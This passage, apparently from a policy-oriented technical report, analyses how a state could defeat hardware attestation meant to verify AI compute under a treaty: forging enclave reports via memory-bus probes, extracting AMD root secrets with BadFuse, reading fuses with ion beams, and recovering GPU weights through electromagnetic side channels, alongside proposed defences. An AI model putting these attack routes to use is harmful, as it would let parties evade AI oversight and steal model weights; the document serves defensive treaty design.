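Suppose a company in a third country lets its model run in B's data centre. The company's server releases the decryption key for the weights only after accepting an attestation. The server sends a fresh nonce, and B forges a report containing that nonce, the expected measurement and a public key whose private key B holds. The report passes every check, so the server encrypts the weights' key using that public key and sends it to B, who decrypts the model on an ordinary computer.

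This is far worse than the side channels that leak weights one at a time, because a single forged report would yield an exact copy of the whole model, however large. An inventory of chips might not reveal the theft either, since the forged report could carry the identity of a listed machine and appear only once. Revoking the stolen key would prevent further releases, but B would keep its copy.

When A tests B's model, A's questions are the secret at risk. B could use a forged report to obtain them before the test, train its model on them, and then run the test in a genuine enclave, producing a score with a valid attestation.

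Protecting the attestation key would not prevent every theft. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' data private by sharing one master key among the enclaves of all its operators. They extracted a private key from one operator's enclave, without attacking Intel's attestation enclaves, and that was enough to obtain the master key. If many enclaves in a treaty system shared one key to the model weights, a probe on one server could likewise expose the weights on every server.

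### Two earlier attacks on DDR4

WireTap, by some of the same researchers, used a similar passive method on DDR4, the previous generation of memory. SecurityWeek reports that the team slowed the memory traffic, recorded it and extracted an SGX attestation key within 45 minutes. TEE.fail showed that newer, faster memory is also vulnerable.

Battering RAM, the other DDR4 attack, both reads and changes memory traffic. It grew out of BadRAM, an attack in which a doctored memory module made an enclave's address and an attacker's address lead to the same memory cells. De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (*BadRAM*, 2025) put that attack's cost at about $10 and used it to break AMD's attestation. The manufacturers responded with firmware that checks for such double addresses when the server starts. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Battering RAM evades this check because its interposer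 behaves normally at startup and creates the second address while the machine is running. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says the attacker needs only limited physical access to the motherboard.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Method | Passive, reads traffic | Active, redirects addresses | Passive, reads traffic |
| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
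| Main result | SGX attestation key | Reading and writing of SGX memory | Forged SGX and TDX reports, signing keys from AMD virtual machines |

The active method, unlike a probe alone, can change an enclave's memory after its launch measurement. A would keep receiving genuine attestations while B altered the program. Intel recommends the integrity mode in its newer server processors to defend against attacks based on double addresses. This mode is unlikely to help against WireTap or TEE.fail, because a passive probe changes nothing that an integrity check could detect.

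### The manufacturers' response

Intel and AMD still consider such attacks out of scope. Intel declined to list WireTap and Battering RAM in CVE, the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD confirms that TEE.fail succeeded but says it plans no mitigations.

Existing processors can't be fully repaired. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update to a processor's internal code can change how it encrypts memory. Intel lists its 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected. If a treaty relied on servers already in use, those servers would stay vulnerable until the states replaced them.

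### Fresh encryption for every write

The direct fix is to mix a new number into the encryption each time the processor writes to memory. Equal values would then produce different ciphertexts, so an observer could no longer build a dictionary. Intel's first SGX processors, made for personal computers, did this.

This is harder for memory than for NVIDIA's encrypted link between host and GPU, where messages arrive in order and each end only has to keep count. A program can read any block of memory at any time, and the processor must still have the number it used when it last wrote that block. An 8-byte counter for every 64-byte block would take up another 125 gigabytes for each terabyte of memory. The counters don't fit on the processor, so they have to go into the same outside memory. The processor must then check that nobody has put back an old counter, so each read or write can lead to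 several more.

Intel gave up this protection when it moved SGX to servers and raised the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Sakurai attributes this partly to performance and does not expect a robust hardware repair soon. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned strong memory encryption. They name one other principled repair: integrating the memory more closely with the processor, so that an attacker has no slot for a probe. That limits how much memory a machine can have, and the owner can't add more later.

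A manufacturer could also use fresh encryption only for the small enclaves that sign attestations. This would make attestations much harder to forge and add little overhead, because these enclaves need very little memory. The attack on Secret Network would still work, however, because the program's own keys would remain in ordinary encrypted memory.

Even fresh encryption of all memory would leave the addresses visible. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues recorded the addresses that an enclave's program requested and recovered detailed access patterns. They could see only requests for data that was not in the processor's cache. Such patterns can be enough to reconstruct the text that a tokenizer processes, so B might still learn some of A's questions.

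### Tying an attestation to a guarded building

Many of the services affected by TEE.fail have kept their hardware and begun to check where it is, because an attacker needs physical access to a server to fit a probe to it. Proposals for these checks add evidence of the server's location, supplied by the building's operator.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) uses a TPM, a security chip separate from the processor. The TPM records hashes of the software a server loads at start-up and signs them on request. The data centre's operator certifies the TPMs in its buildings, and a verifier asks for two signed statements, one from the enclave and one from the TPM.

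The enclave's attestation and the TPM's statement must come from the same machine. Otherwise a cheater could run the enclave on their own premises and forward the verifier's request for a TPM statement to a server in a reputable data centre. In the strongest version of the design, the TPM records the hypervisor and a software TPM that serves the virtual machine. The software TPM has a signing key that works only if those records match the approved software. The enclave includes a hash of that key in its attestation. A statement relayed from another machine would involve a different key, whose hash would not match the one in the attestation.

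The team built this on Intel TDX servers in Google's cloud and proved mathematically that it resists an attacker who controls all the host's software. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the hardware's signatures, but TEE.fail makes this possible. A forger with a key extracted from a machine at home could probably rent one approved cloud server to supply the TPM's half, then write the matching hash into a forged enclave report. To prevent this, the verifier would also have to check that the processor named in the report is one of those in the building.

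Sakurai's TEE Anchor checks this directly and does not need a TPM. Each processor has a permanent chip identity, which appears in its attestations or in the manufacturer's certificates. The organisation that runs the building signs a certificate for the identity of each of its processors. The verifier checks the attestation as usual and then looks for the organisation's certificate for the same identity. A forger who extracted a key from a machine at home fails this check, because Intel's certificate ties the key to that machine's processor, which the organisation has not certified. This check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests, compared with 300 to 550 milliseconds for a TPM's statement. The organisation can also withdraw its certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD.

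Intel and AMD offer related schemes. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements work much like TEE Anchor but only on Intel's processors. AMD can give a cloud company attestation keys that identify the company, but apparently doesn't give them to every organisation that asks. TEE Anchor covers Intel, AMD and Arm, though Sakurai could test the Arm version only in an emulator because no suitable hardware was available.

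### When the building belongs to the suspect

These schemes show that a machine belongs to a particular organisation, and the verifier has to decide whether to trust that organisation. Sakurai excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party" and argue that a cloud company would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain by attacking its own servers. A state that wanted to train a forbidden model might judge this differently, and it may have no cloud customers to lose. If B signed certificates for its own processors, A would learn that B holds the processors, which is the situation A is worried about.

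Checking the host's software would not solve this. In the Proof of Cloud design, A could refuse any server whose hypervisor it had not approved, including one with the kernel changes that TEE.fail needs. But B could first start the server with the modified kernel, extract the provisioning key, remove the probe, and then start the approved software. The server would pass A's check, and the extracted key would still work.

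The technique becomes more useful if someone other than B signs the certificates. A's inspectors, or a joint body, could record each processor's identity when B installs it and certify only the machines they have seen. Rezabek and colleagues mention a similar option for privately owned hardware, in which a trusted authority would vouch for machines kept in tamper-evident enclosures with intrusion records. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate project, keeps a registry of processors and their locations, run jointly by several independent organisations. Its members may have to witness a machine in person or fit it with tamper-evident radio tags, and new entries need a majority vote. Sakurai presents avoiding these steps as an advantage of TEE Anchor. For two states that distrust each other, however, these steps are the most useful part of the scheme, although both states would have to approve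 each new entry, rather than a majority of members.

A list of approved processors would force B to attack the listed machines themselves, but the effort probably wouldn't deter a state. If each of the 1,250 servers in a 10,000-GPU data centre took 45 minutes, as in the WireTap attack, one probe working around the clock could attack them all in 39 days, and ten probes could do it in four. This estimate excludes the time needed to fit the probe and assumes that attacking DDR5 machines takes no longer than attacking DDR4 ones.

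An inspector who opened a server during the attack could see the interposer. But the stolen key works without the interposer, so an inspector who came a month later might find nothing. Instead of relying on occasional visits, A would need seals or cameras that covered the servers all the time, and the certificate's reliability would depend on them.

A would also have to deal with keys that B extracted before the guarding began. The proposals assume that machines have not been compromised when they arrive, and a forged report made with an old key would carry the right chip identity. Sakurai suggests resetting a machine's attestation data when the organisation installs it. A could also have the servers updated once they were under guard, which would change their attestation keys. A could then reject reports from the earlier version, so B's stolen keys would be useless. This would fail if B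 had copied the root secret, because B could then derive the new version's key.

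## BadFuse: extracting the root secret of an AMD server chip by software

Updating a chip's firmware does not help against an attacker who has copied its root secret. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026), Muyan Shen and Yu Qin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences describe how they copied this secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP.

BadFuse extracts the chip's root secret using only software, so B could carry it out remotely. The attacker needs administrator rights and must be able to rewrite the server's start-up firmware, for instance through the board's management controller. Buhren and colleagues had already extracted the same secret in 2021 by disturbing the processor's supply voltage, but that typically requires opening the server.

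### A new key for each firmware version

AMD's first enclaves signed every report with one fixed key per chip. An attacker could reinstall old firmware with a known flaw, break into the security processor, copy the key and forge reports showing that the chip ran the newest firmware. AMD could fix the flaw in an update, but a stolen key remained valid.

With SEV-SNP, AMD introduced keys that change with the firmware version. When the chip starts, code that AMD built permanently into it reads the root secret from the fuses and hashes it repeatedly. The older the firmware, the more times the chip hashes the secret before handing over the result. In a chain of four values, the root secret is *s*₃ and the others are

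*s*₂ = H(*s*₃), *s*₁ = H(*s*₂), *s*₀ = H(*s*₁)

where H is a hash function, which is practically impossible to reverse.

| Firmware version | Value it receives | Versions whose keys it can compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (oldest) | *s*₀ | 0 |
| 1 | *s*₁ | 0 and 1 |
| 2 | *s*₂ | 0, 1 and 2 |
| 3 (newest) | *s*₃, the root secret | All |

Suppose researchers find a flaw in version 1 and AMD releases version 2. B can reinstall version 1, break in and copy *s*₁. It can then forge reports for versions 0 and 1, but it can't work out *s*₂, because it would have to reverse the hash. If A rejects every report for a version below 2, B can't use *s*₁ to forge a report that A accepts.

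Real version numbers run from 0 to 255. Milan has three such chains, one each for the bootloader (the first firmware that the security processor loads), the SEV firmware and the main processor's microcode. The result of one chain feeds into the next. AMD lets newer firmware compute older keys so that, after an update, a machine can keep signing with its previous key until the new certificate is available.

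### From old firmware to the fuses

In the first stage, which Shen and Qin call MilanLaunchy, the attacker runs their own code on the security processor. This stage exploits a flaw that AMD (2021) announced in a security bulletin and rated medium severity (6.9 out of 10). The bulletin gave no technical details, and nobody had published a working attack.

On Milan, AMD's signature on encrypted firmware covers the encrypted file but not the decrypted program. An attacker who can change the decryption key can therefore turn a genuine, signed file into a different program without invalidating the signature. Milan checks the decryption key, but the check relies on a secret that is the same in every Milan chip. Shen and Qin used this flaw to take control of the security processor while the server started normally.

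AMD could not change the faulty code, which is a permanent part of the chip, so it stopped distributing encrypted firmware for Milan and raised the bootloader's version number. Milan still accepts the old bootloader, so an attacker can reinstall it, but the chip then releases only the value for the lowest version, which is *s*₀ in the example above. Shen and Qin consider this an effective defence against MilanLaunchy alone.

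The second stage, BadFuse, gets past this defence through the fuses. A fuse stores one bit, and the chip can burn the fuse to change the bit from 0 to 1 but can never change it back. AMD protected the root secret's fuses against reading but not against writing. The start-up code reads them once and then blocks further reading until someone cuts the power. The bootloader can burn fuses because server manufacturers need to store their own settings, and the circuit for this also accepts commands for the fuses that hold the secret.

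Shen and Qin found two ways to learn the secret by writing to the chip's fuses. They could burn in a fingerprint of their own public key, so that the chip accepted firmware they had signed. When they gave this firmware the highest version number, the chip output a value equivalent to the root secret. They could also try to set one bit of the secret to 1 and see whether the chip's attestation key changed. If it stayed the same, the bit was already 1. AMD had designed error checks that could have blocked this method, but had left them switched off.

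B could install the old firmware once, copy the root secret and put the current firmware back. It could then sign reports for the current version, or for one that AMD has not released yet. Refusing old firmware would no longer protect A, and neither would further updates, because B could compute each new key as soon as the chip could.

Seals and cameras, the main defence against bus probes, would not reveal any of this either. B could also run the attack on many servers at once, whereas a probe has to be moved from machine to machine. The bit-by-bit method needs a restart for each of the secret's 256 bits, and these restarts might show up in power records. But if a treaty covered servers that B had owned for years, B could have finished before anyone kept such records. Shen and Qin have published the code for the complete attack, so B would not have to develop it.

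### AMD's answer and the newer generations

Shen and Qin reported BadFuse to AMD on 8 April 2026. Three weeks later AMD replied that its expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary". AMD argued that the attack depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed. AMD's public notice, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), does not mention the fuses. In it, AMD calls the first stage a legacy attack that it mitigated in 2021 and says this stage does not work on modern firmware.

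AMD's statement about modern firmware is correct, but B decides which firmware its servers run. The 2021 fix did not prevent the first stage and relied on version numbers to limit the damage. BadFuse removes that limit, so the fix does not protect against the two stages together. Asad and colleagues correctly point out that the attack did not break the mathematics of the key derivation. AMD could therefore keep the versioned keys in future chips if it protected the fuses properly.

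It is only partly known whether newer AMD processors have the same weakness. Shen and Qin compared how each generation checks its firmware, but they tested the fuse attack only on Milan. AMD's later bulletin, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), covers a separate problem that Shen also reported.

| Generation | Flaw behind MilanLaunchy | Writable root secret | Code execution disclosed in August 2026 |
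|---|---|---|---|
| Milan (EPYC 7003) | Yes | Demonstrated | Yes, firmware fix available |
| Genoa and Siena (EPYC 9004 and 8004) | No | Not tested | Yes, firmware fix available |
| Turin (EPYC 9005) | No | Not tested | Yes, firmware fix available |

The newer generations also compare the decrypted program with a signed hash, so MilanLaunchy fails on them. An attacker would need another way to run code on the security processor, and the August bulletin describes one that requires physical access. AMD considers this attack outside its threat model but issued fixes. If the fuses on Genoa or Turin were also writable, B might be able to combine the two weaknesses to obtain those chips' root secrets, though nobody has shown this. A should ask AMD whether their fuses are writable before relying on either generation.

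AMD released the Milan fix for the code-execution problem in December 2025 but left the bootloader's version number unchanged. If the other version numbers also stayed the same, a chip would sign with the same key before and after the fix, and someone who stole the key from an unpatched chip could pass that chip off as patched. The bulletin lists a flag in the attestation report that seems meant to show whether the fix is present, but anyone who has the key can forge a report with the flag set.

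The Hacker News (2026) reports two later attacks on AMD's enclaves, Mior and Skyfall. AMD plans to give server makers platform firmware fixes for Mior in December and for Skyfall in November. A treaty would have to specify how long B may keep using its machines while it waits for such a fix.

Updates can repair many of these flaws. When researchers found a faulty signature check in the microcode loader, AMD issued an update and let customers confirm in the attestation report that the machine had it. But Milan's faulty start-up code is permanent. Shen and Qin do not know whether the fuse circuit lacks write protection or has a protection that AMD left off. Even if AMD could switch one on, a chip whose secret someone has already copied would stay compromised, because neither that protection nor clean firmware can give it a new root secret.

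### Rejecting a whole generation

A could respond by refusing all Milan attestations, which is technically easy. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), each processor generation has its own root key, so A can remove Milan's key from its list and continue to accept Genoa and Turin. However, Siena shares Genoa's keys, so if Genoa were compromised, A would have to reject Siena too or tell the two apart by the product name in their certificates.

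Rejecting individual chips would be less disruptive, but A would rarely know which ones B had attacked. AMD's revocation list could hardly single out one chip, because standard revocation lists identify certificates by serial number and every chip certificate has the serial number zero. AMD could stop issuing certificates for a stolen identity, but existing certificates last seven years and B could keep copies. A would therefore need its own list of rejected chips.

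The attack may leave traces that help with this. The bit-by-bit method ends with every bit of the secret set to 1, so the chip's own signatures should no longer match AMD's certificate. An inspector could check for this by starting a server with AMD's genuine firmware and requesting a report on the spot. But neither AMD nor Shen and Qin describe such a test, and it might not detect use of the other method.

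Rejecting Milan would be expensive for a treaty that relies on installed hardware. An H100's report is only as trustworthy as its host's, so every GPU behind a Milan processor would also lose its protection. If a 10,000-GPU data centre used only Milan hosts, B would have to replace the processors in all 1,250 of its eight-GPU servers, and the motherboards too, because Genoa needs a different socket. During the replacement, either A would have to accept reports that B could forge, or B would have to switch the machines off.

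B would also worry that A might exaggerate a flaw to force a rival's data centres offline. The treaty could settle in advance what evidence is enough to reject a chip generation, who judges that evidence and how long the owner has to replace the chips.

A could reject the Milan generation for some purposes only. It could immediately stop releasing test questions to Milan machines, because it can't take back a secret once B has it. It could still accept Milan reports as B's declaration of what it runs, give them no more weight than a signed letter, and check them by inspection. This would keep the data centre open, but A would lose most of the benefit of the enclaves.

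### Valid signatures without a break-in

Gloria Z points out that anyone who has a chip's key, or can certify one, can produce valid attestations for any program without possessing the chip. The manufacturer can therefore do this without BadFuse.

AMD's specification suggests that the company can do both. AMD generates a certificate for a particular chip and firmware version when a customer requests it, even for versions it has not released, so that customers can prepare for updates. On Milan, the permitted version numbers allow more than 500 million combinations per chip. AMD must be able to compute the right public key for each certificate, so it almost certainly keeps every chip's root secret or a value that serves the same purpose. Someone who copied those stored values could sign for all the chips they cover, whereas BadFuse obtains only one chip's secret at a time.

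AMD could also generate a new key and certify it under an existing chip's identity. A could guard against this by collecting the certificates for all of B's processors when the treaty begins, including those for future versions. A given chip and version should always have the same public key, so A would notice if AMD later certified a different one. But this check would not expose a signature made with a copy of the real secret.

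The keys that AMD gives cloud companies are riskier still. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes a secret for each combination of company and processor generation, rather than for each chip. AMD's key system creates the secret and gives the company the values derived from it. The certificates don't identify the processor, so A couldn't compare them with its inventory. A treaty should accept only keys that belong to individual chips.

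If the United States were the prover, it could in principle order AMD to sign a report for a program that never ran. As the verifier, it could use AMD's help to pose as an approved enclave and obtain B's weights through key release. It could also fabricate a report showing that B had run a forbidden model. B would know the report was false but would struggle to prove it to other states, since a genuine report would look the same. There is no evidence that AMD has done any of this. A rival state would still have to consider the risk, particularly because AMD's help would leave no trace in B's buildings, unlike an attack on a chip.

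### More keys and open designs

Gloria Z suggests spreading trust over several parties by using more keys. Suppose two manufacturers each have an independent 10% chance of helping someone cheat. If A demands signatures from both, the chance of a successful forgery falls to 1%. But if both machines hold the same secrets, the chance that at least one leaks them is 19%. The same trade-off arose when Schnabl and colleagues proposed repeating an audit on several vendors' enclaves.

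The 1% figure also assumes that the two chances of forgery are independent. AMD and Intel are subject to the same government, so a single order could cover both, and the chance of forgery might stay close to 10%. A second signature would add far more assurance if it came from a manufacturer that the other state trusted. Both machines would also have to run the program and compare the results, because a second security chip that only signed the AMD processor's output would sign false output too.

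Another option is to keep the manufacturer from learning the secret. A physically unclonable function derives a chip's secret from tiny random manufacturing differences, so nobody chooses it or burns it in. Inspectors from both states could then record and certify each chip's public key. Gloria Z names this as a way to avoid trusting whoever supplies the keys. The two states would still need to know that the chip had no hidden circuit for revealing its secret.

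Open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra address that problem. They are designs for a root of trust, the small part of a chip that guards its secrets and checks its first firmware. Engineers from both states could read such a design and look for mistakes like the missing write protection. AMD has not published how Milan protects its root secret, so Shen and Qin had to work out the protection from the firmware and from tests on real chips.

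AMD's history provides some evidence that publishing firmware helps people find its flaws. Google and AMD audited the security processor's firmware before the first release of SEV-SNP and found several vulnerabilities, yet Milan's fuses remained writable. After AMD published part of the firmware in 2023, an outside researcher, Tom Dohrmann, found more flaws, including typing errors and missing checks on inputs. Two rival states would have strong reasons to examine published firmware, though they might still miss the worst flaw.

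Gloria Z notes that fabrication and the supply chain remain opaque even when a chip's design is open, so the states would need some way to check that the finished chips match the design. The rest of the processor, including its memory encryption, could stay closed. If the states let the factory install the secrets, it could keep copies. These designs would also help only with new chips, not with the existing servers a treaty would have to start with.

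Of the two remedies, open designs protect better against flaws like BadFuse, while independent keys protect better against a manufacturer under pressure. A treaty would need both, with keys that neither state's manufacturers had ever held. Even then, the design would control only what the chip's own circuits can read and write, so a state with laboratory instruments could try to read the fuses directly.

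## Reading fused keys under a microscope: the RP2350 chip and what follows for AI accelerators

Root secrets occupy only a few hundred fuses, and fuses keep their values without power. A government that had no software attack like BadFuse could take a processor apart and look for the secret in the silicon. IOActive, a security company, has shown how this works on a much simpler chip, Raspberry Pi's RP2350 microcontroller.

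Raspberry Pi launched the chip in August 2024 and offered $10,000 to the first person who could extract a secret from its one-time-programmable memory. Nobody succeeded within a month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports four successful entries, including IOActive's, and the company paid the full prize for each. All four attacks required physical access to the chip.

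### How an ion beam shows stored bits

The RP2350 stores each bit in an antifuse, which starts as an insulator and conducts once a high voltage has punctured it. An intact antifuse stands for 0 and a punctured one for 1. An ordinary fuse instead starts as a conductor and breaks when a strong current passes through it.

A blown metal fuse leaves a gap that is visible under a microscope. Programming a modern antifuse punctures insulation only about a nanometre thick, and the hole is too small to see with an ordinary scanning electron microscope. Synopsys, which designed the RP2350's antifuse memory, advertised that its contents were "virtually impossible to detect" by physical attack. A transmission electron microscope, which is more powerful, can show the puncture in a very thin slice of the chip. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues estimate in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric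 Breakdown Antifuses* (2025) that this takes about a day per bit and would cost more than half a million dollars for a 256-bit key.

The IOActive team looked for the puncture's electrical effect instead. They removed the chip's package, polished away the layers of wiring above the memory and scanned the exposed contacts with a focused ion beam. The ions knock electrons out of the surface, and a detector collects these electrons to form an image. The ions also carry positive charge. If that charge cannot drain away from a contact, the contact becomes positive and pulls the electrons back, so it looks dark. A punctured antifuse lets the charge escape, so its contact looks bright. Chip makers already use this technique, called passive voltage contrast, to find manufacturing faults. A plain electron beam does not work on this memory because the beam's negative charge switches off the transistor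 in every cell.

On the RP2350, two cells share each contact, so the image shows only whether at least one of them holds a 1.

| First bit | Second bit | Contact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Dark |
| 0 | 1 | Bright |
| 1 | 0 | Bright |
| 1 | 1 | Bright |

If one cell of each pair belongs to a key and the other is blank, the attacker can read the whole key. Zonenberg and colleagues think this is common in practice. If two random 256-bit keys shared the contacts instead, about 64 contacts would be dark, and the attacker would know that both bits at each of those were 0. That would leave about 192 undetermined bits in each key, far too many to guess. Raspberry Pi therefore says that IOActive has "(almost)" demonstrated the extraction of stored data.

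The owner of an RP2350 can exploit this limit by storing the opposite of each key bit in the partner cell, which makes every contact bright. The team believes an attacker could defeat this by disabling one cell in each pair with the ion beam, but has not demonstrated it. As a further precaution, Raspberry Pi suggests storing a larger block of data and computing the key as its hash, so that an attacker has to recover the whole block.

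### The cost of one key

The team needed two test chips and about three days in the laboratory to work out which contact held which bit. After that, they could read 2,048 contacts on a prepared chip in about an hour. Their white paper, *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025), estimates that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks of preparation on blank chips, then one to two days for each target. An ion beam instrument costs several hundred thousand dollars, but the University of Washington rented one out for $200 an hour, plus $165 an hour for a member of staff. At those rates, five hours would cost $1,825.

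Alarms built into the chip help little because the attacker reads the memory while the chip is switched off. Zonenberg and colleagues say the same of active shields, wire meshes that detect someone cutting into a running chip.

Reading the fuses this way destroys the chip. If the method worked on a server processor, B would gain a key that could sign attestations for any program but lose the processor. If A had an inventory, B would have to explain the missing processor at the next inspection. Processors do fail, so a treaty should require B to keep the broken ones and show them to inspectors. B would also have to destroy one processor for each identity it wanted to forge, which would be a slow way to falsify the reports of 1,250 servers, but a single identity might be enough for a theft through key release.

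### Lasers on a working chip

Semi-invasive attacks open the package but leave the chip working. Kévin Courdesses, another of the prize winners, ground away part of the RP2350's package to expose the back of the silicon. He then fired a brief laser pulse just before the chip checked a program's signature. Light frees electrons in silicon, so a well-timed pulse can make a circuit malfunction. The pulse made the chip check a different program, which had a valid signature, and then run his unsigned one. An unsigned program may be able to read the secret memory.

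Courdesses built his equipment on a limited budget, and Raspberry Pi says the contest made it lower its estimate of what such attacks cost. Aedan Cullen, another winner, interrupted the power supply to the fuse memory at a precise moment, without opening the package. This made the chip misread its security settings and turn its debugging functions back on.

Both attacks relied on weaknesses in the RP2350's start-up process, which Raspberry Pi expects to fix in a later version. To use similar methods on a server processor, B would have to find comparable weaknesses there. Passive voltage contrast depends much less on such weaknesses, because it detects the physical difference between a stored 0 and a stored 1.

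A laser can also read bits while a chip is holding them. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so an infrared beam can reach the transistors from the back of the chip, and thinning the silicon lets more light through. The reflected light varies slightly with the voltage in the transistor that the beam hits. In laser logic state imaging, the operator makes the chip's supply voltage ripple at a known frequency. A transistor that is on passes the ripple to the reflected light much more strongly than one that is off, so a scan shows which transistors are on. *Trojan Awakener* (2021) uses this method to find dormant malicious circuits, but the same kind of image could show a key held in a register.

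The bits must stay unchanged during the scan. If a processor read its root secret at start-up, used it and then erased it, an attacker would have very little time to scan it. The attacker would have to stop the chip's clock at the right moment, or restart the chip many times and measure the same instant at each start.

### What transfers to an AI accelerator

The RP2350 is made on a 40-nanometre process, while NVIDIA's H100 and B200 use a much newer 5-nanometre-class process, though these names no longer give the size of any particular part. Smaller features may protect an antifuse less than one might expect, because voltage contrast only has to separate neighbouring contacts and does not have to show the puncture itself. A memory cell on the RP2350 measures about 571 by 438 nanometres. Part of the cell needs thick insulation to survive the programming voltage, so the cell probably shrinks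 less than ordinary circuits do. Zonenberg and colleagues expect their method to work on many antifuse designs and manufacturing processes, but they had tested it only on the RP2350's when Raspberry Pi announced the results.

How an attacker can read a key also depends on the type of fuse. In another common type, the current pushes a metal-rich coating to one end of a narrow strip, and an attacker who removes the layers above can see the bare patch with an electron microscope. Before relying on an accelerator, A should ask the manufacturer which type of fuse the chip uses.

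Small features are a bigger obstacle for lasers. Infrared light that passes through silicon has a wavelength of more than 1,000 nanometres, and even with special lenses it cannot resolve details smaller than about 200 nanometres. On the most advanced chips, a spot that size covers several transistors, so their signals mix.

An H100 is mounted with its wiring facing down, on a larger piece of silicon that connects it to its memory stacks. Polishing down to the fuses from the wiring side would first require separating the chip from this assembly without damaging it. The back of the chip faces up, towards the cooler, so it is easier to reach with light. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used infrared light to photograph the layout of a GPU from the back. That GPU was in NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras. An H100 would be harder to keep cool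 with its back exposed, because it uses far more power.

Zonenberg and colleagues recommend that chip designers encrypt the fuse contents. An attacker who read the fuses would then also have to find the decryption circuit among millions of others and work out what it does. This is much harder than reading a memory, whose regular rows are easy to recognise. But if every copy of the chip had the same circuit and built-in key, a state would have to do this work only once and could practise on chips it had bought.

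A physically unclonable function goes further by leaving no secret in the fuses. One common kind uses memory cells whose start-up values differ from chip to chip. The chip turns this pattern into a key each time it starts, using stored data to correct any cells whose values have changed. A scan of the fuses would find only the correction data, which should not reveal the key by itself. This makes attacks on a switched-off chip much harder. But the chip still has to hold the key while it signs an attestation, and a laser or a probe could in principle read it then, so a running chip needs other protection.

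Cost would not stop a state, since even the half a million dollars for reading a 256-bit key by slicing the chip is small next to the cost of a data centre. But slicing can destroy neighbouring bits, and a root secret exists in only one chip, so there is no second copy to recover them from. A state could hire specialists, keep its own instruments and ruin hundreds of processors while it learned the technique.

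IOActive's experiment does not show that anyone can read the root secret of an AMD or Intel server processor or an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, because the team did not attack a leading-edge chip, encrypted fuses or a physically unclonable function. But a state that had read one of these secrets would have strong reason to hide its success, so a lack of published attacks would not reassure A much.

### Why attackers would go for the key

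A microscope is useful against keys because they are so short. A model with a trillion weights of 8 bits each takes up 8 × 10¹² bits. Compared with a 384-bit key, that is

8 × 10¹² / 384 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁰

or about 20 billion times as much data. At the 2,048 bits an hour that IOActive achieved, reading the weights would take nearly 450,000 years, even if they were stored in fuses. In fact they sit in memory that loses its contents when the power is off. It is much easier to read the key, forge an attestation and let the owner's server send the key to the weights.

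One physical method targets the weights directly. Whenever a bit in a chip changes, a small current flows and produces a faint electromagnetic signal. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) used these signals to recover weights from two of NVIDIA's small Jetson computers running image-recognition networks.

The chip computes a neuron's weighted sum step by step, overwriting the old sum with the new one each time. Suppose the sum so far is 4, or 0100 in binary, and the attacker knows the next input, *x*, and wants to find its weight, *w*. The new sum is 4 + *wx*. The table shows how many bits would change for three candidate weights.

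| Candidate weight | Bits changed if *x* = 2 | Bits changed if *x* = 3 | Bits changed if *x* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

If the signal is strongest for an input of 3 and weakest for an input of 4, the weight is 2. The attacker then knows the new sum and can move on to the next weight. Because a GPU does many other things at the same time, the attacker has to compare a very large number of recordings to see the differences.

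### Weights recovered from running GPUs

The BarraCUDA team, which already knew each network's architecture, removed the GPU's cooler and put a probe next to components near the chip. The later attack, Kraken, targeted the GPU's Tensor Cores, which do most of the matrix multiplication in AI models.

| Chip and process | Position of the probe | What the attack recovered | Recordings needed | Source |
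|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano, 20 nm | Next to the chip | 9,564 parameters from two layers | Up to 20 million | BarraCUDA |
| Jetson Orin Nano, 8 nm | Next to the chip | 316 parameters from one layer | Up to 3 million | BarraCUDA |
| Jetson Orin Nano, 8 nm | Above the chip | All 288 weights of one small layer | About 100,000 or 300,000 on average | Kraken |
| GeForce RTX 4090, 5 nm class | 1 metre away, behind glass | Strong hints about single weights | 2 million | Kraken |

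The Kraken paper gives both averages for the third row, and either would be a clear improvement on the millions of recordings used in the first attack on the Jetson Nano. The gain came from a better model of the signal: a GPU runs threads in groups of 32, and the team added up the bit changes of all the threads that used the same weight.

On the Jetson Nano, the recordings took ten days and the analysis took about six minutes per weight. At that speed, an 8-billion-parameter model would take more than 91,000 years on one machine, or about nine years on 10,000 machines. This estimate favours the attacker because it assumes a data-centre GPU would leak as clearly as a small one. An H100 has 132 of the processing blocks that produce the signal, compared with eight in the Jetson Orin Nano, and Horvath and colleagues expect that a large model might require several probes.

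Language models are harder targets in another way. Kraken recovered the 288 weights by setting some inputs to zero so that the result depended on one weight at a time. A chatbot's user can't set inputs this way, so the attacker has to consider many weights at once.

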